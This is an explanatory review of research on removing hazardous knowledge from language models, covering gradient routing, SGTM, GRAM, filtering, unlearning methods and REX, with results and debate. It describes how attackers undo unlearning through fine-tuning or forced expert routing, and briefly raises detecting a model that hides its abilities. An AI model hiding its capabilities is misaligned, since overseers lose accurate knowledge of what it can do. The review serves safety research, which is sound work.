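Researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more than filtering did. With half of them labeled, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) puts the rise in loss at about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering. When all of them were labeled, filtering best resisted attempts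 to retrain the model on the removed stories. Routing also made the model worse on all other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

A second test used a model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on biology papers and 1.9 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. After 32 steps of repair training on web text and an attempt to reteach the biology with two documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the papers but only 0.03 higher on web text. Retraining on two documents is a very weak attack. The loss on the papers stayed 0.17 higher even when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the loss calculation, so the neurons had also held related knowledge that nobody had labelled.

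### SGTM

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, traced much of the damage to masking gradients at intermediate values, which also changes the gradients of all the weights further back, including ones that should learn normally. Their variant, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes every gradient as usual and sets some to zero just before the optimizer uses them. In each layer, it reserves a few neurons and one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within attention) for the forget set.

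| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget set | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as general | Shared weights only | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on general text with the reserved weights switched off prepares the shared weights to work without them after deletion. Text goes into the unlabelled group when the classifier isn't confident either way.

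Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They hid the labels of a varying share of the Spanish stories. At every nonzero share they tested, SGTM removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but the SGTM model learned English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, its final loss on English was about what a filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

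They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the shared weights. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Leakage for filtering would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

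A harder test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. Wikipedia's own classifier sorted each article into one category, and the forget set was the biology category, 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine or chemistry can also contain a lot of biology, so the labels missed some of it, as they would in practice. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to perform as badly.

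| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models were better at general knowledge than the unfiltered one, because they spent the freed training steps on general articles. As Shilov and colleagues emphasise, SGTM had the highest loss on biology for any given loss on the retained subjects. But a developer who needs a good medical model might still prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology and harmed performance on medicine far less.

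SGTM's removal was also hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until it matched the unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU, the approximate method that scrambles internal representations, needed 50 steps. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 350. The SGTM model took longer than the weakly filtered one partly because it was slightly worse in general. It took about as long to recover as a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, and recovered faster at first.

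The model's performance before deletion matters just as much to the laboratory, and SGTM's standard settings did badly on this. Labelled biology could train only a small part of the network, so even with the reserved weights in place, the model performed on biology like one trained with 85% less compute. Reserving more neurons and letting biology update some shared weights cut this gap to 30%. The same change weakened the deletion, lowering the gap afterwards from 99% to 88%.

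### GRAM

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a design meant to produce several good versions at once. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. In each layer, it keeps one large feed-forward network for general knowledge and adds a small one for each hazardous topic:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the large network and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. The text's label determines which module runs during training, and the developer chooses afterwards. Neither step uses a learned router.

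Three settings control the training:

- **Auxiliary factor** ($p_{\text{af}}$) sets how often the program draws text from each hazardous topic. A factor of 3 means three times as often as in ordinary training.
- **Auxiliary spread** ($p_{\text{as}}$) is the probability that a hazardous batch updates the shared weights as well as its module. The shared weights are everything outside the modules, including attention.
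- **Core robustness** ($p_{\text{cr}}$) is the probability that a general batch also switches on and trains one module, picked at random.

The shared weights and each module have separate AdamW optimizers, because a single optimizer could keep changing weights whose gradients the program had set to zero.

Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each topic throughout training, and fit a curve $L_i(s)$ that gives the loss on topic $i$ after $s$ steps. For a model $M$ with loss $\ell(M, i)$ and the ordinary baseline $B$,

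$$\text{CR}(M,i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M,i))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell(B,i))}$$

The inverse $L_i^{-1}$ turns a loss into the number of steps the baseline needed to reach it. A ratio of 0.6 means the model does as well on the topic as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. Ratios should be low for removed topics and near 1 for everything else.

Small differences in loss can produce large differences in this ratio. If the baseline's loss fell in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$, a model whose loss was 5% higher would have a ratio of $1.05^{-10} \approx 0.61$. Rathi and Radford's figure of 1/7,000 for token filtering is on a different scale from these ratios, because they compared the filtered model with unfiltered models of many sizes, each trained to completion.

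### The test on four hazardous topics

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. Roland and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each topic made up about a quarter of a percent of the data. The general data included ordinary scientific papers so that a module couldn't look useful just by learning how papers are formatted.

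Each GRAM module had 49 million weights. The auxiliary factor was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other topics, the auxiliary spread was 0.5 and the core robustness was 0.2. The researchers wanted five versions of the model, one with no hazardous topic and four with one topic each. They compared GRAM with three other ways to get them:

| Method | How it produces the five versions | Training compute | Models to store |
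|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Trains each version from scratch on permitted data | 5 | 5 |
| LoRA | Trains one filtered base, then an adapter per topic | 1 | 1, plus adapters |
| MaxEnt | Edits a finished model once per version | 1 | 5 |
| GRAM | Switches modules on or off | 1 | 1, including modules |

MaxEnt is an approximate unlearning method that trains the finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when given text about a removed topic. A second term in the loss preserves the model's performance on the retained data.

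GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching data filtering on general text, on the topics they kept and on the topics they removed. MaxEnt seemed to remove the topics, but most of what it had suppressed came back in the elicitation test, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens about a removed topic. A smaller experiment with children's stories, where topics such as alien encounters stood in for hazardous ones, shows the same pattern.

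| Compute ratio | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on knowing English. A ratio well above zero therefore doesn't mean that removal failed, and it is more useful to compare the ratio with that of the filtered models.

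The elicitation test was mild. It used half a million tokens, about 1.3% of the baseline's data for each topic, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million to attack their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

### Where the fivefold saving comes from

If training one model takes compute $C$, producing five versions by filtering takes $5C$, because each version needs a separate run. GRAM trains only once, which takes about $C$. An active module makes the network slightly larger, so Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training a little to compensate.

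The saving therefore depends on how many versions the developer wants. The safety team's two versions would require $2C$ with filtering, and GRAM would halve that. LoRA on a filtered base saves as much as GRAM and gives a stronger guarantee, because the base was never trained on the hazardous text that the filter caught.

Four modules that work in any combination give $2^4 = 16$ versions of a model. Data filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM's advantage over LoRA appears when a developer wants several topics at once. With all four GRAM modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, but turning on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse at every topic.

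Roland and colleagues were surprised that GRAM's modules combine better than separately trained adapters, because GRAM never trains with more than one module on. They don't have a clear explanation. One plausible reason is that separately trained adapters repeat each other's corrections. Suppose the filtered base model gives some technical term a score of 2 where 3 would be right. Each of four adapters learns to add 1, so together they raise the score to 6. In GRAM, half of the hazardous batches also update the shared weights, so knowledge that several topics need can be stored there once. General batches also train with a random module on, which makes modules less likely to interfere with other text. The module's architecture seems to matter much less, since the results hardly changed when the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters but kept its training procedure.

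The test may also have been easy for LoRA. An adapter can store what a model learns from 40 million tokens, but a real virology collection could be far larger. Roland and colleagues caution that LoRA may not be competitive when fine-tuning is longer.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million weights trained on about 1 billion tokens to 5 billion weights trained on 99 billion tokens. Hazardous text stayed at 1% of the general text, and they compared versions that kept virology and removed the other three topics. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at all seven sizes. The compute ratio on removed topics fell as the models grew.

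Roland and colleagues suspect that this happens because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which help on every topic. A large baseline also learns the specialised content, so a model without that content falls further behind. But the baseline improves with size too, and they point out that the larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The safety team cares about what the public version can do, so it can't tell from a falling ratio alone whether that version is safe.

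The elicitation results also improved with model size, but the attack used the same half a million tokens on every model. That is a much smaller amount relative to the training data of a model trained on 99 billion tokens.

At 5 billion weights, GRAM broke the trend by doing unexpectedly well on virology, which it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in their software. The software splits large batches into microbatches, and in the smaller GRAM runs, gradients from general microbatches had leaked into the modules' updates and diluted them. The researchers had compensated by drawing hazardous text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the leak but kept the extra text. In a check at 200 million weights, the fix raised GRAM's ratio on kept topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed topics almost unchanged, which supports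 their explanation. There was only one run at 2 billion weights and one at 5 billion, so the evidence is weakest at the sizes closest to real products.

### Absorption and missing labels

The strongest argument for routing is that it removes knowledge more thoroughly than filtering or LoRA when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM ran and updated the shared weights and all four modules on it. After the researchers deleted the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. GRAM needed a changed architecture with much smaller modules to do well in this test.

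Cloud and colleagues call the likely cause "absorption". Training on labelled virology text gives the module features that are useful across virology. Those features also help predict unlabelled virology text, so the shared weights have less error to learn from.

The effect appears even in a toy model. Suppose the model predicts a virology fact correctly when a shared weight and a module weight add up to 1. A labelled document raises only the module weight, by half of the gap between the current sum and 1. An unlabelled document raises both weights, each by a quarter of the gap. Labelled and unlabelled documents alternate, starting with a labelled one.

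| After | Shared weight | Module weight |
|---|---|---|
| First labelled document | 0 | 0.50 |
| First unlabelled document | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Second labelled document | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Second unlabelled document | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Many more of both | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Deleting the module leaves 0.17 of the fact. With filtering, the unlabelled documents would train only the shared weight, until it reached 1. If the first document is unlabelled, the shared weight ends at 0.33 instead of 0.17, so labelled examples are probably most useful early in training.

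Absorption requires the module to be on when the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, runs a single expert for each document and treats unlabelled text as general, so the hazardous expert is off for all of that text. In tests by Cloud and colleagues, deleting that expert removed nothing unless every story in the forget set had a label. Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in their bilingual model of English and Spanish. Without any masking, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved weights than English did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the shared weights, so absorption explains at most part of SGTM's low leakage.

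The half-labelled test is less favourable to GRAM than the gap between 0.60 and 0.85 suggests. The researchers hid labels at random, so every kind of virology text still had labelled examples. A developer could therefore train a classifier on the labelled half, use it to label the rest, and then filter. In practice, however, a classifier's errors are systematic. If it misses every Russian paper on a technique, the module may have learned nothing that helps with those papers, and the shared weights would have to learn them. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The best available evidence on them is the Wikipedia experiment, because it used labels from a real classifier.

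When the classifier misses a hazardous document, both SGTM and GRAM can still absorb it into their removable parts if it is marked as unlabelled. If it is labelled "general" instead, SGTM switches the reserved weights off, and GRAM, in its main experiment, ran a module on only a fifth of such batches, chosen at random. The shared weights then learn the document much as they would in ordinary training. The developer should therefore keep a third label for uncertain documents and use it generously.

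### Whether routing beats filtering

Nardo argues for routing because a capable model will learn dangerous facts from mislabelled text if they help it predict that text, and routing at least allows those facts to be stored in a removable module. Routing also provides many versions of a model from one training run. It might allow monitoring too, since a developer could turn a module down partway and watch how the model's behaviour changes. When Roland and colleagues scaled a module's output from zero to full strength, the model's ability on that topic rose smoothly and its general ability stayed the same. Nardo also hopes this method could reveal when a model is hiding what it can do, but nobody in this exchange has shown that it does.

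A commenter on Nardo's post doubts the central claim, because gradients that pass back through the module's weights also reach earlier layers, which may learn the hazardous knowledge. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that a routed model still learns significantly more of this knowledge than a filtered one. SGTM prevents such leakage for labelled text, because no shared weights learn from that text, and the measured leakage from unlabelled text was small. GRAM deliberately lets the shared weights learn from labelled text half the time, and its performance on removed topics was still close to that of a filtered model.

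Sanderson replied that frontier laboratories will choose by performance, and that routing performs worse. In the 2024 experiments, the more a model forgot, the worse it became at everything else. He expected filtering to perform better when labels are complete. He also saw no evidence that routed models resist retraining as well as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. But he agreed that routing is possible much more often, since partial labels are far easier to get than a clean dataset.

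The later results weaken Sanderson's objection about performance without removing it. SGTM's compute penalty on general knowledge was 5%, and GRAM's general performance in the 800-million-weight test was close to the baseline's. In the fine-tuning tests, both resisted recovery about as well as filtering, though at small scale and under modest attacks. Filtering still has a practical advantage because developers can use it without changing how the model trains, which Sanderson doesn't mention. It can also work with a poor classifier if the threshold is low enough, as Rathi and Radford found. For a company that wants one public model and can label its data well, filtering looks like the better choice. The case for GRAM is strongest when there are several hazardous topics and several groups of trusted users.

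### Why deleting a module is not exact removal

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the strictest form of GRAM, which freezes the general weights during training on hazardous text. In the main experiment, the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so half of the hazardous batches also updated the general weights. Deleting a module does not undo those updates. GRAM is therefore localized removal, and the evidence that it removes the knowledge is that the remaining model behaves like one trained on filtered data.

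Roland and colleagues allowed the updates because doing so improves the model. The table shows the results on the children's stories when they varied only the auxiliary spread.

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At a spread of 1, fine-tuning restored almost everything. At a spread of 0, hazardous text never updates the shared weights directly. It can still influence them through the modules, because some general batches run with a module on.

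A developer could also close this path by setting the core robustness to 0. The content of the hazardous text would then have no effect on the shared weights. If every label were right, deleting all the modules would leave exactly the model that a run that skipped the hazardous batches would have produced. However, the laboratory version would be worse. With core robustness at 0 in the story experiment, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with the modules deleted but 0.87 with one of them on, because the modules had never learned not to interfere with general text.

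SGTM's removal is inexact for a different reason. Labelled text from the forget set never updates the shared weights, but unlabelled text trains all the weights together. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the articles outside biology were unlabelled, so the reserved weights influenced the shared ones for most of the training.

None of this rules out GRAM for the virology request, because the safety team can test the public version for hazardous ability. But GRAM, as the researchers ran it, could not give a publisher or regulator proof that certain documents no longer influence the model.

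### Entangled topics and the step from research to products

Anthropic considers it possible that no method can separate some hazardous abilities from harmless ones. Much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily damage others that depend on the same knowledge. They hope routing will do less of this damage than filtering does. In SGTM's Wikipedia experiments, removing biology also set the model back by 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment. GRAM's virology module learned from all kinds of virology papers, including harmless ones, so the public version without it would also lose knowledge that students and doctors use.

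A capable model might also work out missing knowledge from material in the prompt. A reply under Roland and colleagues' post argues that removal would still help, because a company that runs the model itself can watch for such material and supplying millions of tokens of virology makes each attempt expensive. The first argument doesn't apply to open-weight models.

All the GRAM experiments stopped after pretraining and measured loss, not performance on practical tasks. Nobody knows how instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant, would affect the modules. Roland and colleagues say it could either strengthen or weaken the separation. A developer could fine-tune each version separately, but that gives up part of the saving. Fine-tuning once with the virology module on seems riskier, because the shared weights could learn from answers that draw on the module.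 There is some evidence for filtered models, which Rathi and Radford trained to refuse medical questions. The model that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Roland and colleagues also expect that building GRAM into a production system would take a lot of work and add complexity that frontier developers may not want. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says GRAM has not been used in any of its production models and adds that "we're not sure it ever will be".

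## Removing data from a model that was not built for it

Most existing models have no shards, no removable modules and no log of which documents went into which batch. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model may have only the finished weights, so it can't replay the training or delete a part. If the woman from the patients' forum writes to such a company, it can change the model only by editing those weights, which is approximate unlearning. If it also had an old checkpoint, it could use MSA, which came closer to retraining in tests than methods that start from the final weights alone. Editing the weights doesn't remove text the product keeps elsewhere, such as in a search index or an assistant's memory. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* warns that tests of the model alone can't show that text has been removed from those places.

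### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent trains the model on the forget set with the direction of the update reversed, so that each step makes the text less likely. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $x$, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

This quantity has no lowest value, so the training has no natural stopping point. The gradient also grows as the model forgets. If the model gives the right token a probability of $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a token the model still predicts with 99% confidence and 0.99 for one it has practically forgotten. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on retained data to limit the damage.

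Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how soon the push fades. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the NPO update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

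$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the text is ten billion times less likely than before. A 100-token passage becomes that much less likely when each token's probability drops by about a fifth. Lizzo and Heck note that NPO damages the model much more slowly than gradient ascent does, and that it turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

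Representation misdirection (RMU) is the method that scrambles a model's internal activations. If $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a number that sets the distance, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\lVert h(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls activations on the forget set towards the random point, and the second keeps activations on retained text close to the original model's.

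All three take far less compute than retraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine approximate methods on three mixture-of-experts models, as baselines for its own method, REX. Each biology run took 2,142 steps with 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 280 million tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on about 21,000 times as many. NPO also has to run the frozen copy on the forget set, while RMU saves compute by updating only three layers. But developers have to search for good settings, which vary a lot between models. The weight $\alpha$ on retained text was 634 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 4.45 for Google's Gemma 4.

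The table shows results for four of the nine methods on Qwen3.5. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the WMDP test, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and guessing scores 25% on both. The last column gives the WMDP-Bio score after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction tuning.

| | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | School mathematics | WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
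| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0% | (model already ruined) |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 81.2% | 74.7% | 82.2% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, and gradient difference and NPO removed little. RMU appeared to work until the fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning used no life-science data.

### How unlearning damages related knowledge

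Gradient ascent ruined the model in all six of Jin and colleagues' tests, which covered biology and cybersecurity. On Gemma 4, it cut the school mathematics score from 71.4% to 0%, but the hazardous cybersecurity score only from 50.8% to 43.6%. A model uses the same weights for many subjects, so a large update to remove one text can damage other abilities more than the targeted one.

An average over all subjects can hide a larger loss in some of them. RMU lowered Gemma 4's MMLU score from 74.3% to 70.0% overall, but from 81.5% to 60.4% on the test's ten biology and health subjects.

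Mixture-of-experts models have a problem of their own, because retained text protects an expert only when the router sends some of that text to it. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, write the gradient for one expert as

$$-\,p^{f}\, \bar g^{f} + \lambda\, p^{r}\, \bar g^{r}$$

where $p^f$ and $p^r$ are the shares of forget-set and retained tokens that use the expert, $\bar g^f$ and $\bar g^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight on retained data. Suppose an expert processes 20% of the virology tokens but only 1% of the general ones. Its forgetting term then has 20 times the weight of its protective term. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 would balance this expert and hold back every other one far too much. Xie and colleagues instead give more weight to the retained tokens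 that happen to use the neglected experts. Compared with the strongest earlier method, this improved the retained abilities by 9% in relative terms at a similar level of forgetting.

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning tends to make the router send forget-set tokens to different experts while leaving the knowledge intact in the old ones. Someone with the weights can then recover that knowledge by forcing the model to use the old experts. Unlearning also changes which experts process retained text. In the worst case, the overlap between the experts chosen for that text before and after unlearning was 0.21, where 1 would mean no change. GRIP blocks router updates that would change the choice of experts for retained text, which raised the overlap to at least 0.94 and cut the knowledge recovered by forcing experts from 11% to 3%.

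### Why removed knowledge comes back

Preventing removed knowledge from returning has proved harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities.

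When a model recalls removed facts after fine-tuning on the same subject, the facts may have stayed in its weights, or the fine-tuning may have taught them again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that separates the two. They unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%, splitting the set so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. If the model recalls facts from the 20%, those facts must have stayed in the weights.

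They traced the problem to the geometry of the activations. Each activation is a long list of numbers, and across many tokens these lists vary mostly along a few directions. Unlearning mainly changes the model along those dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. For a direction along which the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share recovered after $T$ steps is roughly

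$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

with $c$ a constant. If an attacker recovers 90% along a dominant direction, the same number of steps recovers only about 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore strips out the dominant directions before it computes the unlearning loss.

They tested it on an 8-billion-weight Llama model with WMDP's cybersecurity questions, combining it with two other techniques: MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward networks away from their original directions, and CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients.

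| | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last combination kept 82% of its removal, compared with 10% for RMU, and lost almost no general knowledge. MCU did very little when added to RMU alone, so the gain came from the combination, and CIR seems to have contributed most of it. This is still the best result among the low-compute edits described here, but it comes from one 8-billion-weight model and an attacker who used only part of the original forget set.

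Other work attributes the return of removed knowledge to the shape of the loss. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves the weights in a narrow dip in the loss, where a small change in any of several directions brings the knowledge back. Sharpness-aware training widens the dip by optimising against the worst small change to the weights at each step. Xiao and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training still separates forgotten from retained text mainly along the dominant directions.

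Unlearning that fine-tuning would undo is easier to maintain if a company never releases its weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes K-FADE, an unlearning method whose effect doesn't survive full fine-tuning. But the developer can save the change K-FADE made to the weights and apply it again afterwards. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could do this after every fine-tuning job.

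### Copying the behaviour into new weights

One experiment suggests that no method that targets only a model's outputs will fully remove what the model learned. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's predictions on both languages until the two practically agreed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

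The knowledge therefore stayed in the old weights even after the outputs matched, and copying the behaviour into fresh weights left it behind. Lee and colleagues turned this into a removal method. The developer unlearns the data cheaply, then trains a new model to imitate the result. A version called UNDO saves compute by damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

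Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ is its strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (a fresh start). Training the damaged model on the unlearned model's outputs then repairs its general abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes. It needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

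That is an improvement over retraining when nobody can label the data, but it loses most of the appeal of approximate unlearning. UNDO makes more sense for a developer who already planned to distil the model into a smaller one. Its strongest results come from small models and artificial tasks, though it also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

### Training choices that affect later unlearning

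How a model learned a fact also affects how well a developer can remove it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion weights on facts about invented people, changing only the wording. They then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or by subtracting a fine-tuning update.

Facts were harder to remove when the training data stated them in three different ways and the retained facts in only one. Removal was easier when the retained facts had three versions and the facts to be removed had one. When every fact had three versions, unlearning worked better overall than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suspect that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more orderly way. The first result is a problem for the publisher, because its most important stories are also the ones other sites have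 rewritten most often.

Packing several facts into one passage mattered even more. Wu and colleagues scored each method so that 0.5 means the model lost the facts it was meant to keep as fast as the facts targeted for removal. With one fact per training example, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, scores fell to about 0.5 in all but one combination of model, dataset and method. Removing whole paragraphs, or single facts that each had their own sentence, worked better. A company might therefore be able to remove all of the woman's posts, but not just her diagnosis from a post that also describes her job.

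A developer could use these findings by rewriting data before training, which would increase the amount of text to train on. But all the experiments removed facts learned in fine-tuning, so nobody has shown that the same holds for pretraining.

Two other methods change the training procedure. *Ready2Unlearn* (2025) simulates removal during training, so that later gradient ascent on data marked as revocable stays stable. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary pretraining on filtered data with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject. It was tested with medicine as the subject, on a model with 1 billion weights. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, an attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. Both methods have to be applied during training, so they can't help a developer whose model is already trained.

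### How REX moves knowledge into new experts

SGTM and GRAM steer hazardous knowledge into removable parts during pretraining. REX, which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to do the same with a mixture-of-experts model that has already learned such knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and the router picks eight per layer for every token. REX adds eight experts to each layer. The training that follows has three components and, for biology, uses 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text.

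**Expert expansion** decides what the new experts start from. The program counts how often each expert processes hazardous and general text and subtracts one share from the other:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

An expert that handles 30% of the hazardous tokens and 28% of the general ones scores only 2 points, because it handles many tokens of both kinds. One that handles 12% of the hazardous tokens and 1% of the general ones scores 11. The eight highest scorers in each layer become the templates for the new experts. REX then halves the originals' weights. Leaving them at full strength would let them compete with their copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would severely harm general abilities.

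**Selective gradient masking** works much as in SGTM. Hazardous text can update only the new experts. General text can update only the old ones, and the new experts are hidden from the router while the model processes it. Attention and the other shared weights stay frozen. Because the old experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge stored in them to fade.

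**Routing differentiation** trains the router to separate the two kinds of text. One loss term penalises the router if the new experts receive less than 75% of the routing weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. But an expert can enter the top eight with very little weight, so a second term acts on the ranking. If $s_8$ is the eighth-highest score among the old experts and $h_{\max}$ the highest among the new ones, the penalty on general text is

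$$\max\left(0,\; 0.1 - (s_8 - h_{\max})\right)$$

This pushes every new expert at least 0.1 below the cut-off. Across the three models, the new experts' share of the routing weight on hazardous biology rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

The developer then deletes the new experts and their router rows, and applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

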